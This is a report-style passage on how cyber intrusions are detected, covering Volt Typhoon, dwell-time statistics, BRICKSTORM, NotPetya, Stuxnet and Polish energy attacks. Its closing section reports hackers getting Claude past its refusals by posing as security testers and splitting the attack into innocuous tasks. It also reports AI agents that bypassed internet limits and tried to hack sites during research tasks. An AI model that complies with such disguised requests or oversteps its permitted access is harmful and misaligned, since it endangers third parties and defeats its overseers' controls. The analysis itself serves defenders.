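For years, officials described Volt Typhoon as extremely sophisticated, but Zetter points out that they and researchers published little evidence for this. The break-in at Littleton supports her point. The hackers entered through a flaw that had had a fix available for months, and the utility's rarely changed passwords and open network made the rest easier. The 2026 report is better evidence of skill because it describes several zero-days and a disciplined way of hiding traffic, but most of the details come from one company.

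The simpler intrusions may matter more for the claim under test. At Littleton, the intruders used stolen passwords and a known flaw and stayed for about ten months, so a less skilled group might have managed it too. If so, defenders can't expect to notice nearly every group that lacks exceptional skill.

China denies any involvement. The public evidence that the hackers are Chinese is mostly circumstantial. An outsider could imitate some of it, such as working hours and internet addresses, but imitating all of it over several years would be harder. Microsoft, Lumen and five governments agree on the attribution, and governments may also have secret evidence. Confidence is sometimes lower for individual break-ins. In 2024, Black Lotus Labs attributed the Versa attacks to Volt Typhoon with only moderate confidence.

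Hacking groups also share relay networks, which makes it even harder to tell who did what. The KV-botnet served several Chinese state-sponsored groups. Zorz also describes research by Cisco's security team, Talos, on hackers it calls UAT-11473, who exploited the same Cisco flaw through infrastructure that overlaps considerably with Silent Train. They may be part of Volt Typhoon or a different group with access to the same devices. If they are a different group, less of this activity is evidence of Volt Typhoon's aims.

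Those aims are the least certain part of the account. In 2023 Microsoft expected the group to spy as well as prepare for disruption. The American agencies later said its behaviour did not fit traditional espionage, partly because it took so little data. Later findings weaken that argument. According to a 2025 Dragos report cited by The Record, the group steals maps, network diagrams and operating instructions. Horka told Zetter that his team had seen it take documents about military operations, and he thought it was combining espionage with pre-positioning.

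Part of the disagreement may come from looking at different victims. The agencies based their assessment on investigations at infrastructure operators, whereas Lumen's list includes defence contractors and universities that do military research, which have more secrets to steal. Some stolen files fit either aim. A plan of a power grid would help someone attack it, but an intelligence service might collect it even if no one had decided to attack.

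The group's choice of targets also has more than one possible explanation. Lawler never found a good reason why it had picked his utility, except that "we had a hole and they found it". If Volt Typhoon enters any infrastructure network with an unrepaired firewall, its presence in Littleton is weak evidence of a plan for war. Across many victims, Black Lotus Labs found the most targets in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases and communications links. California and Texas are also the two most populous states, so they would likely have many victims anyway. Hawaii has fewer than 1.5 million people, so its place on the list is better evidence that the group chose targets for their military importance.

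## How long intrusions last, and who finds them

Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for at least five years, but most intrusions that investigators find are much shorter. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company, formerly part of FireEye, that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time (how long an intruder is present before being detected) was 14 days in its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. For espionage alone, the median was 122 days.

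Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases. Somebody outside the organisation told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the other 14%.

### The decline since 2011

Intrusions used to last far longer, at least among Mandiant's clients. The table lists some of the years for which Mandiant gave both the median duration and the share of victims that found the intrusion themselves.

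| Year | Median dwell time | Found by the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 6% |
| 2014 | 205 days | 30% |
| 2019 | 56 days | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 days | 59% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% |

The 2011 figures come from an early edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends*. The 2014 figures come from FireEye's *Statement for the Record* (2015), which the company submitted to Congress, and the 2019 and 2020 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine. The median also fell in most of the years between. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) gives a median of 99 days for 2016, and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives 10 days for 2023.

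The drop from 416 days to 14 exaggerates the improvement because the cases changed. Mandiant had found that 6% of victims discovered intrusions themselves, and it testified in 2012 that this figure described break-ins by "APT" groups, the industry's name for skilled and persistent groups that mostly work for governments. The 2025 median also covers ordinary criminals. The 122 days for espionage is therefore a fairer comparison with the 416 days of 2011, which implies a fall of about 70% instead of 97%.

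That is still a large fall. CISO MAG reports that Mandiant attributed the drop to 24 days in 2020 partly to better detection and partly to a surge in ransomware and other extortion. Progress also seems uneven, since victims found a larger share of intrusions themselves in 2020 than in 2025 (last column of the table).

### Extortionists and spies

Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, so they have to reveal the intrusion to get paid. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time, found it themselves 41% of the time, and heard about it from other outsiders 15% of the time. When a ransom note is the first sign of an intrusion, the dwell time mostly measures how fast the attackers worked.

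The 2024 medians in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) fit this explanation. Intrusions went undetected for a median of 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, 10 when the victim found the intrusion, and 26 when an outsider did. Outsiders may look slow partly because they get the harder cases, which the victim has already failed to notice. The gap was wider in 2017, when the medians were 57.5 days for victims and 186 for outsiders.

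Criminals have also become faster at handing over access to each other. Often one group breaks in and another carries out the extortion. The median time between the first group gaining access and the second getting it fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A defender who treats the first infection as minor and leaves it for a few hours may by then be dealing with the second group.

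A spy has no ransom to collect, so has no need to reveal the intrusion. Stolen information is often more useful if its owner doesn't know it was taken, and staying hidden lets the spy keep stealing. Mandiant found the same 122-day median for North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get remote jobs and earn money for their government. These workers deceive the employer before their first login, and the employer creates their account and gives them the password, so there may be no break-in to detect.

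A press release from the security company Darktrace, carried by KBI.Media, divides Chinese-linked intrusions into two types. One type is quick, with a median dwell time of about 10 days and data often stolen within 48 hours, while the other aims for long-term access.

Because extortion and espionage intrusions differ so much in length, a single median for both depends heavily on how many of each Mandiant investigates. It is also a poor guide to the longest cases. If 60 of 100 intrusions are ransomware attacks that last 5 days and the other 40 are espionage cases that last 300 days, the median is 5 days. It would still be 5 days if the espionage cases lasted 3,000 days.

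### BRICKSTORM and the 90-day log

Some of the longest intrusions in Mandiant's recent work involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on edge devices and other machines that usually can't run security software. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe investigations since March 2025 at American law firms, technology companies, and firms that supply software or outsourced services. They suspect the intruders are linked to China. The intruders had gone undetected for a mean of 393 days. A few very long cases can raise a mean, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median.

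Security teams often don't monitor such machines or collect their logs centrally, and some don't have a complete list of them. Installing fixes promptly may not keep intruders out either. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw on average a week before its maker releases a fix.

The BRICKSTORM intruders typically moved from an edge device to the system that manages the victim's virtual machines, which are computers that exist as software. They logged in through valid accounts, probably with passwords that their malware on the edge device had captured. In at least two cases they then copied whole virtual machines, including ones that store the organisation's accounts and passwords. The copies probably contained security software, but it never ran because the intruders never switched the copies on. They could read the files without doing so.

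The management system did record this. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruders used the built-in administrator's account to make a copy and delete it within 28 minutes. A defender who collected that log could have asked whether anyone had meant to make the copy. As with the water company's backup, the log entry alone would not have been enough to tell.

Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If one of them discovers an intruder 393 days after the break-in, it has no logs from about the first ten months, including the break-in itself. Yoder and colleagues say this happened in many of the BRICKSTORM cases, so Mandiant often couldn't determine how the intruders had got in. Without those logs, a victim may not know which weakness to fix and may have to assume that the intruders took everything they could reach.

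Some devices keep logs for much less than ninety days. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), another security company's annual report, found that problems with keeping logs had doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls that kept their logs for only seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours. Attackers often get in through firewalls, so the most useful logs may be the first to be deleted.

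In September 2025, Volexity investigated an intrusion in which the defenders didn't know the entry point. VPNCentral's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls* reports that the first suspicious sign was a storage device contacting an unfamiliar domain instead of its maker's servers. The intruders had been inside for at least 18 months and had reached the device through the victim's own VPN, which made their traffic look internal (The Hacker News, 2026).

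After a clean-up removed the backdoor the victim knew about from a storage device, the intruders returned using stolen administrator logins for the firewall and installed new malware on a different storage device. Investigators then found BRICKSTORM on a firewall at the company that managed the victim's IT. The intruders had infected that firewall at around the same time as the victim's first device, and Volexity believes they used the IT company to reach the victim.

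The BRICKSTORM intruders also prepared for being discovered. At one victim, they installed a new copy of the backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months later. A company that monitored its network for only a few weeks after the clean-up would have seen no sign of it.

The intruders still left some evidence. In several cases they had deleted BRICKSTORM from the machine, but investigators found it in old backups. This supports the claim that intrusions leave evidence that can be found later, although the evidence often did not show how the intrusion began.

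### What dwell-time figures leave out

Mandiant's statistics can only include intrusions that somebody found. SecurityWeek reports that the longest intrusion Mandiant dealt with in 2013 had lasted six years and three months. It must have started around 2007, but it could not appear in the statistics for any year before 2013.

A simplified example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose every hidden intrusion has the same chance p of discovery each day, so that the share still hidden after t days is (1 − p)^t. If the true median is 400 days, then (1 − p)^400 = ½, and p is about 0.17%. Now suppose investigators observe only the first year of each intrusion. The share still hidden at the end is

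(½)^(365/400) ≈ 0.53

So defenders have found 47% of the intrusions, and the other 53% are missing from the data. Defenders had found half of the known cases, about 23% of all intrusions, by day 154. A researcher with perfect records of every known case would report a median of 154 days, when the true median is 400 days.

The problem gets worse as intruders get better at hiding:

| True median | Still hidden after a year | Median among those found |
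|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 8% | 89 days |
| 400 days | 53% | 154 days |
| 1,000 days | 78% | 171 days |
| 4,000 days | 94% | 180 days |

The last column can't rise above about 183 days, half the observation period, however long the true median is. Intruders who stay hidden for three years would produce almost the same statistics as those who stay hidden for eleven.

Mandiant doesn't stop looking after a year, so its figures are less distorted than this. If intruders had used the same methods at the same rate for decades, the old cases found each year would make up for the new ones still hidden. The bias is strongest for new methods, because nobody can yet have found a ten-year intrusion that relies on a technique from 2024. The constant daily chance of discovery is also a simplification, since an intruder becomes harder to find after going quiet and easier to find after stealing a lot of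 data in a single night.

Some intrusions never enter the data, because the intruder leaves before anyone notices. For others, the recorded dwell time is too short. Investigators can only count from the earliest trace they have, so missing logs make an intrusion look more recent than it was. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the NSA and Canada's cybersecurity agency, describes a victim whose intruders had access from April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025. Their earliest recorded activity was on 11 April 2024, when they used a hidden control page that was already on one of the victim's web servers. The agencies could not tell when or how the intruders had put it there, so the 510 days from its first recorded use to 3 September 2025 are a minimum.

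The results also depend on who the investigator's clients are. Sophos reports a median of only three days across 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025, 84% of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median was two days for customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring and five for those that called it in to investigate. Monitoring probably explains some of the difference, but organisations that pay for it may also be more careful in other ways. Neither company's figures cover organisations that never noticed an intruder and so never asked for help.

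Intruders can do serious damage even when the dwell time is short. In Sophos's cases, attackers typically stole data about 79 hours after the attack began and were detected less than two hours after the theft. At the victim that CISA describes, the intruders copied a database of accounts on the first recorded day. Finding them within Mandiant's median of 14 days would have prevented much of the later spying, but not the theft of the passwords in that database.

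### Why more victims mean more risk for the attacker

An intrusion is harder to hide from 100 organisations than from one. If each victim had a 1% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n victims would notice is 1 − 0.99^n. This is about 10% for 10 victims, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500.

Having more victims also shortens the time until the first discovery. If each intrusion on its own would stay hidden for a median of 400 days, as in the earlier example, the median time until the first of 100 independent victims discovers its intrusion is four days.

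The SolarWinds operation had about 100 victims and lasted for months, so the example must leave something out. Each victim's chance of noticing the intrusion may have been much lower than in the example. The victims' chances were also probably not independent, because organisations buy the same products and security software and so share many blind spots. If no customer can monitor a certain kind of storage device, a hundred victims are no more likely to notice an intrusion there than one is.

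Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the attackers' method is invisible to everyone's monitoring, and a 50% chance that each victim has a 2% chance of noticing it. A single victim still has a 1% chance on average of noticing. But the chance that at least one of 100 victims notices is now only 43%, and even with a million victims it can't exceed 50%.

Victims that share an IT provider are also less independent than they look. If one company monitors the networks of 50 clients, an intruder may only have to evade one team. But if that team finds the intruder at one client, it will probably check the other 49.

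The odds of detection also depend on which victims the attackers choose. A few organisations have a far better than 1% chance of noticing an intrusion, and an intruder who avoids them can attack many others with less risk. The SolarWinds attackers instead broke into FireEye, whose investigators were unusually good at finding intruders. Attackers can't always avoid such organisations, because they may need access to a particular one.

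Finally, somebody who notices an odd event has to recognise what it means and tell others, which took about six months in the SolarWinds case. "Noticing" in the calculation above requires all of these steps, so a 1% chance per victim is less pessimistic than it sounds.

### Who raises the alarm

Known discoveries have come from very different observers, each with access to different evidence:

| Who noticed | Case | What they noticed |
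|---|---|---|
| The victim | FireEye, 2020 | A second device on an employee's account |
| A security supplier | CCleaner, 2017 | A file its product had blocked at a customer |
| A network operator | Volt Typhoon's relay networks | Unexplained traffic between hijacked devices |
| A government agency | Littleton, 2023 | The FBI has not said publicly |
| Someone who wasn't looking | XZ Utils, 2024 | Logins that took half a second too long |

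The victim can see its own network in the most detail and knows best what is normal there, but it cannot see other networks. A small organisation may also have nobody to read an alert.

A supplier can compare files across its customers, and if the same unusual file turns up at three of them, it is less likely to be a coincidence. A carrier such as Lumen can compare traffic in a similar way. Neither can easily tell whether a particular login was legitimate.

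Government agencies can learn of an intrusion from the attackers' side, for example by monitoring a server the attackers use, and so find victims that don't suspect anything. Warnings from agencies were once especially important. In 2015 FireEye told Congress that outsiders had alerted the victim in 70% of cases, and that the outsider was "likely the FBI". It cited a Washington Post report that the US government had notified 3,000 companies in 2013. Such warnings help only if the victim believes them, which Littleton's manager at first did not. An agency may also delay a warning to protect its source.

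Accidental discoveries, such as those of the XZ Utils and LiteLLM compromises, usually depend on a flaw in the attackers' work. They can expose intruders that every security product has missed, but defenders can't plan for them.

An intruder has to avoid all of these observers, and avoiding one can expose them to another. Volt Typhoon's relay devices hid its location from victims but created traffic that Lumen could follow. BRICKSTORM sits on devices without security software, but it still has to contact its operators. Yoder and colleagues note that such a device should rarely contact the internet except to fetch updates or send crash reports to its maker. Its normal behaviour varies much less than an employee's, so an unfamiliar connection is a stronger clue and causes fewer false alarms. Defenders can spot one only if they record the device's connections, and many do not.

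### How one discovery helps other victims

Once an indicator of compromise is published, other organisations can search for it without repeating the original investigation, as the domain used in the SolarWinds attack allowed thousands of Orion customers to do. Searching for such a domain produces few false positives, because ordinary programs would not normally contact it.

The BRICKSTORM intruders avoided leaving a shared trace of this kind. Across its investigations, Mandiant never saw them reuse a control domain or a copy of the malware. Changing even one character in a file changes its fingerprint, so a fingerprint from one victim would not have matched the backdoor at the next.

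Yoder and colleagues therefore published rules that search for patterns inside the backdoor rather than for one exact file. The rules were the most effective way of finding BRICKSTORM on these devices, and several of Mandiant's customers discovered it by running them on their backups. Mandiant also released a free scanning script for machines that can't run ordinary security software.

CISA and its partners published their own indicators and rules on 4 December 2025, based on eight samples of the backdoor. On 19 December they added three more samples, two of which were written in a different programming language from the first eight. The attackers were evidently still developing the backdoor, so rules that match existing versions may miss later ones.

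Rules like these also work only when there is a file to examine. When intruders rely on built-in tools, defenders can only share descriptions of behaviour. For example, Yoder and colleagues suggest looking for edge devices that log in to Windows computers, but warn that some do so legitimately to check a user's account. Each organisation has to work out which of its devices have a good reason to log in, so the search takes longer and requires more skill than looking up a domain.

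Publishing a discovery also doesn't reveal every other victim. Mandiant and others had described BRICKSTORM before most of these cases came to light, and the intruders still went undetected for more than a year on average. Some victims had probably never searched for it, and others may not have known they owned the device it was on.

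## From hidden access to visible damage

An intruder who only copies files has to hide their access, but one who wants to cut off electricity, wipe computers or break machines must also hide the effect or accept that people will notice it. The attackers behind the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and the NotPetya malware of 2017 hid their access for weeks or months, then did obvious damage. Those behind Stuxnet, malware built to sabotage uranium enrichment in Iran, tried to hide the damage as well.

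| Case | Hidden phase | Effect | When victims knew it was an attack | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power cuts, 2015 | More than 6 months | About 225,000 customers lost power in one afternoon | As it happened | Power back within hours, by hand |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 74 days | Computers in many countries became unusable within hours | At once, though it looked like extortion | Victims had to rebuild their systems |
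| Stuxnet, 2007 to 2010 | Nearly 3 years | Centrifuges probably wore out or broke over months | Probably only after outsiders analysed the malware | Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges |

### Power cuts in Ukraine

The fullest public account of the power cuts is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's security centre (E-ISAC) and the training company SANS. It traces the break-ins at three regional electricity companies to the spring of 2015, when employees opened emailed documents that installed malware. The attackers collected passwords and probably soon switched to logging in as authorised users. They then reached the control networks through a VPN that apparently required only a password.

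The attackers spent much of the next six months or more learning to operate all three companies' control systems, since each company ran different software. They also wrote faulty software for the devices that pass commands to substations, and almost certainly tested it on their own equipment.

At about 3:35 p.m. on 23 December, the attackers began using the companies' own control software to open breakers, the switches that disconnect power lines. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that they struck all three companies within 30 minutes. Sobczak and Behr (2016) write in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that utility workers "watched helplessly".

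The attackers could not hide an outage, so they tried to prolong it. They disabled the substation devices so that operators could not close the breakers remotely, wiped computers, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. They also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, but two months later they were still operating under constraints. In December 2016, attackers cut off power from another Ukrainian substation. According to Slowik (2018), the utility again switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. A utility without enough staff to operate its substations by hand might have needed much longer.

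People further away were slower to accept that the 2015 outage was an attack. The SANS analysts privately doubted it at first because power companies have ordinary failures and often blame them on unrelated malware they find afterwards. The analysts changed their minds because of malware samples and interviews with operators.

### NotPetya

NotPetya reached its first victims through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses use. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) found a backdoor in the program's updates from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. The backdoor sent the data it collected to M.E.Doc's own update server during the program's normal update checks, so anyone watching a customer's network would have seen an accounting program contacting its maker.

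On 27 June the attackers used the backdoor to install NotPetya, which then spread by itself. InsideHook quotes Craig Williams of Cisco's security team: "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone." Within hours NotPetya had reached hospitals in Pennsylvania and a chocolate factory in Tasmania, far beyond Ukraine, according to an excerpt in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018). It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others, and caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide.

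NotPetya displayed a demand for a $300 ransom, so victims knew immediately that someone had attacked them. The demand was misleading. ESET concluded that the attackers wanted to cause damage and had made recovery very unlikely, and CISA also thought victims probably couldn't restore their files even if they paid.

Maersk recovered partly by luck. According to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*, the company lost about 150 domain controllers, the servers that store staff accounts and check logins, and had no backups of them. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it just before the attack.

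A faster alarm on 27 June would have helped few of these companies. Detection would have been useful during the previous 74 days, when the backdoor was in place but NotPetya had not yet been deployed. NotPetya is therefore strong evidence against the claim that defenders notice intrusions before harm is done, even though the harm itself was obvious.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed two versions. The earlier one recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. Operators and automatic alarms would both have received normal readings as the pressure climbed.

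The later version, from 2009, ran the centrifuges' rotors about a third too fast for 15 minutes. Roughly a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner found that this version simply suspended the plant's own control program, although many accounts say that it, too, replayed recorded readings. Once suspended, the control program stopped updating the recorded speed, so any screen that displayed it would have kept showing the last normal value.

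The attackers also limited the damage. Langner argues that the earlier version could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The attackers designed this version to stop well before that point, probably so that the strained rotors would fail later, but still sooner than normal.

Centrifuges at Natanz broke routinely even without sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* quotes officials who put ordinary failures at up to 10% a year. At that upper rate, about 33 of the roughly 4,000 centrifuges running in mid-2010 would fail each month. If sabotage broke 10 more each month, the average would rise to about 43. But if failures are independent, chance alone would produce a month with 43 or more about once every 16 or 17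 months, so one such month would be weak evidence of sabotage. Over a year, however, there would be about 520 failures instead of 400, which is far outside the normal variation. Engineers who knew the normal rate would realise that something was wrong, but they might still blame a bad batch of parts.

The plant had a serious problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges, and Stuxnet may have caused it. Langner warns that nobody outside the plant knows how many of its controllers the malware infected, and that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. Stuxnet therefore shows that attackers designed sabotage to look like mechanical trouble, but it doesn't show how well this worked.

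Investigators found Stuxnet through its software, not through the broken centrifuges. In 2007, somebody submitted a copy of the earlier version to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The later version was much easier to notice because it used several zero-days and copied itself from computer to computer. A small Belarusian antivirus company came across it in 2010. On 16 September, Langner's team announced that Stuxnet was built to attack one specific physical target. The team recalls that for months nobody wanted to believe the target was Iran's nuclear programme.

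By then the operation had lasted nearly three years, counting from November 2007, when Symantec believes attackers used an early version. The attackers may have chosen the noisier version deliberately. Langner suspects that they had lost their earlier way of getting the malware into the plant and cared less about staying hidden.

### Gradual damage and apparent accidents

Sabotage can be even subtler when it alters information instead of equipment. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, malware from 2005 that introduced small errors into engineering calculations. It could spread through a facility so that every computer gave the same wrong answer, and repeating the calculation on another machine would not have revealed the error (The Hacker News, 2026).

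Nobody publicly described fast16 for about 20 years. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, writes that attackers used it against Iran. SentinelOne inferred the likely targets by matching the malware's rules to engineering software of the time, but it has not publicly linked fast16 to a known failure. The malware may have done great harm that people blamed on bad engineering, or it may have done very little.

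Sudden damage can also be mistaken for an accident when an innocent explanation is available. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December 2025, attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reports that staff noticed at once but blamed contractors doing maintenance there. The plant reported the failure for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of similar events elsewhere.

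Staff began restoring the systems at about 7:30 and customers never lost heat or electricity, so the wrong explanation did not prevent a good response. The mistake was still risky because the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10 and could have interfered with the repairs. Resetting the controllers deleted their logs, and the attackers destroyed other evidence. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that CERT Polska succeeded only because one router's older software had kept its logs through a reset.

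The Polish staff had time to fix the failure even though they misunderstood it. Many of NotPetya's victims knew they were under attack but could do nothing. Recognising that a failure is an attack matters most when the damage continues or can recur, as at Natanz, where replacing a broken centrifuge would not have protected the next one.

### Why access to office computers is not control of machinery

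An intruder who could read every email on the water company's office network might still be unable to stop a pump. To stop one, they would need a route to the machines that run the pumps, and they would have to learn which controller does what. To damage a pump, they might also have to defeat devices that shut it down when something goes wrong.

E-ISAC and SANS therefore divide such operations into two stages. In the first, attackers break in, steal logins and find a way to the control systems. In the second, they develop and test a way to misuse the equipment, then carry out the attack. The second stage gives defenders more time to detect the intrusion. It also explains why many intrusions never lead to physical effects. CISA learned that intruders had entered three other Ukrainian organisations in the same period without disrupting their operations.

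The attack on a larger Polish heat plant, also on 29 December 2025, shows that intruders with access to office systems can still fail to cause the damage they intend. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes suspicious activity from March 2025, during which intruders gained powerful administrator accounts, copied the account database and looked for industrial control systems. In December attackers tried to wipe the plant's computers, but security software blocked them. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout, but if it was, its attempt failed after nine months of work.

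Even control of some operational technology may not be enough to cause a blackout. On the same day, attackers damaged equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, where many devices still had default passwords. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the power system would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped. The Record quotes a minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The minister may have been thinking of the larger heat plant, which serves about that many customers.

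Precise sabotage is much harder than simply stopping equipment. Langner concluded that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. By contrast, the attackers at the smaller Polish plant needed 11 days to explore the network before they switched off the controllers and locked the operators out with new passwords.

They also reached the heat plant without going through its office network. They entered through a wind farm and crossed a private mobile network to a controller at the plant that still had its default password. A company that watched only the route from its offices to its machinery would have missed them. Attackers can also stop a business without touching its machinery, as the NotPetya attack did by destroying the computers Maersk depended on.

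### Access kept for later

An attacker who keeps access in reserve, as the American agencies believe Volt Typhoon does, can choose to strike during a war or a cold spell, and can prepare to obstruct repairs, as attackers did in Ukraine. Defenders who first notice the intrusion when the attacker strikes may be too late. E-ISAC and SANS suggest that utilities borrow spare equipment from each other after an attack, but that would work much less well if attackers hit dozens of utilities at once.

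On the other hand, unused access has not yet caused any disruption, and the attacker can lose it at any time. The people behind NotPetya apparently lost theirs for a while. On 18 May 2017 they used the M.E.Doc backdoor to release different ransomware, but it infected few computers. According to ESET, this was because M.E.Doc had released an update without the backdoor the day before, apparently to the attackers' surprise, and most users had already installed it. The attackers got the backdoor into another update on 22 June and used it five days later.

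Changes at the target can also make a prepared attack useless while the access remains. Iran altered the number of centrifuges in each group at Natanz, which would have defeated Stuxnet's earlier version. In August 2010, Iran's telecoms provider blocked the servers through which the attackers monitored and updated the malware. This did not stop copies already inside the plant, because Stuxnet could run without instructions from those servers.

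Attackers can guard against such losses by keeping access to many targets. If each of 20 footholds independently has a 50% chance of lasting until a crisis, the probability of losing all 20 is about one in a million. But footholds that depend on the same product can disappear together. M.E.Doc's clean update apparently removed most of the attackers' access within about a day, without anyone at the company needing to know that the backdoor existed.

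## AI systems as intruders: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

As far as anyone knows, people chose the targets and gave the orders in every intrusion described so far in this report. In 2025 hackers used an AI model to do most of the work of an espionage campaign, and in 2026 AI models broke into another company's systems although nobody had told them to. These cases are few and recent, but they are the most direct evidence on whether people notice an AI intruder.

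### An espionage campaign found by the model's maker

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company, maker of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

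The hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It divided each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps, such as using a stolen login or taking data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

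Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The hackers got past this training by posing as employees of a security firm testing defences, and each task they gave Claude looked legitimate by itself. Claude was in much the same position as a detector that checks events one at a time when only the sequence is suspicious.

According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The pace then helped to show that a machine was doing the work, since the system carried out several operations a second at its peak. In their report, Bollinger and colleagues rated an inhuman pace as a poor clue, but they were considering what outside observers could see. Anthropic could see far more because every request to Claude about any of the 30 targets passed through its own service, whereas each victim could see only its own network. The hackers also relied mostly on standard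 open-source tools for security testing, so victims had little new malware to find.

Anthropic writes that it notified affected organisations but does not mention any that had already noticed the intrusion. It also gives no date for the first break-in, so the dwell time is unknown.

This kind of detection works only if attackers use a model run by a company that monitors its customers. Hackers can avoid this monitoring by running a downloadable model on their own machines. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and it has since measured a narrower gap. For any given level of hacking ability, defenders may therefore have this advantage for less than a year.

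Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers. It reported stolen logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Failed login attempts also leave records that an attentive victim might have noticed.

### Agents that tried to hack while doing research

An AI agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had behaved like intruders while working on ordinary questions, such as ones about prescriptions or university statistics. When the agents could not get the data they needed, they bypassed limits on their internet access, and in a few cases they tried to hack the site that held it.

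Much of this evidence comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems. The table gives the main dates in 2026, including that of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that broke in were taking a test of hacking ability, but Hugging Face was not part of the test.

| Target | Agents' activity | Discovery | Public disclosure | Days from first activity to disclosure |
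|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language | 5 May to 18 June | By 23 September | By 23 September | At most 141 |
| US Education Department | 17 June | By 25 September, when Transluce told the department | By 30 September | At most 105 |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency | 20 to 21 June | By 23 September | 23 September, by Transluce and the prime minister | 95 |
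| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI named its agents on 21 July | 5 |

The RubyGems dates come from a timeline in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which lists the RubyGems hack as one that others had already reported. Cable, Chiu and colleagues themselves studied the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web links for its users and records what happens, and found tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from AI agents.

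The earliest activity Transluce is confident about dates from 6 March 2026, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried something more elaborate each time it failed. Weaker signs go back to November 2025. Transluce published these findings on 23 September, 201 days after the first request on 6 March, and the most recent activity it had found was a week old.

The 201-day count ends at publication, so it overstates how long the agents went entirely unnoticed. Others had already reported a wiki that agents used in May and June, and in late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission. But nobody had publicly traced the activity back to March, although anyone could have searched the records.

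All the hacking attempts that Transluce found appear to have failed. Besides the Australian agency and the Education Department, the targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA, and Canada's national library and archive. Cable and colleagues warn that the public records are incomplete, so a successful attempt could be missing from them.

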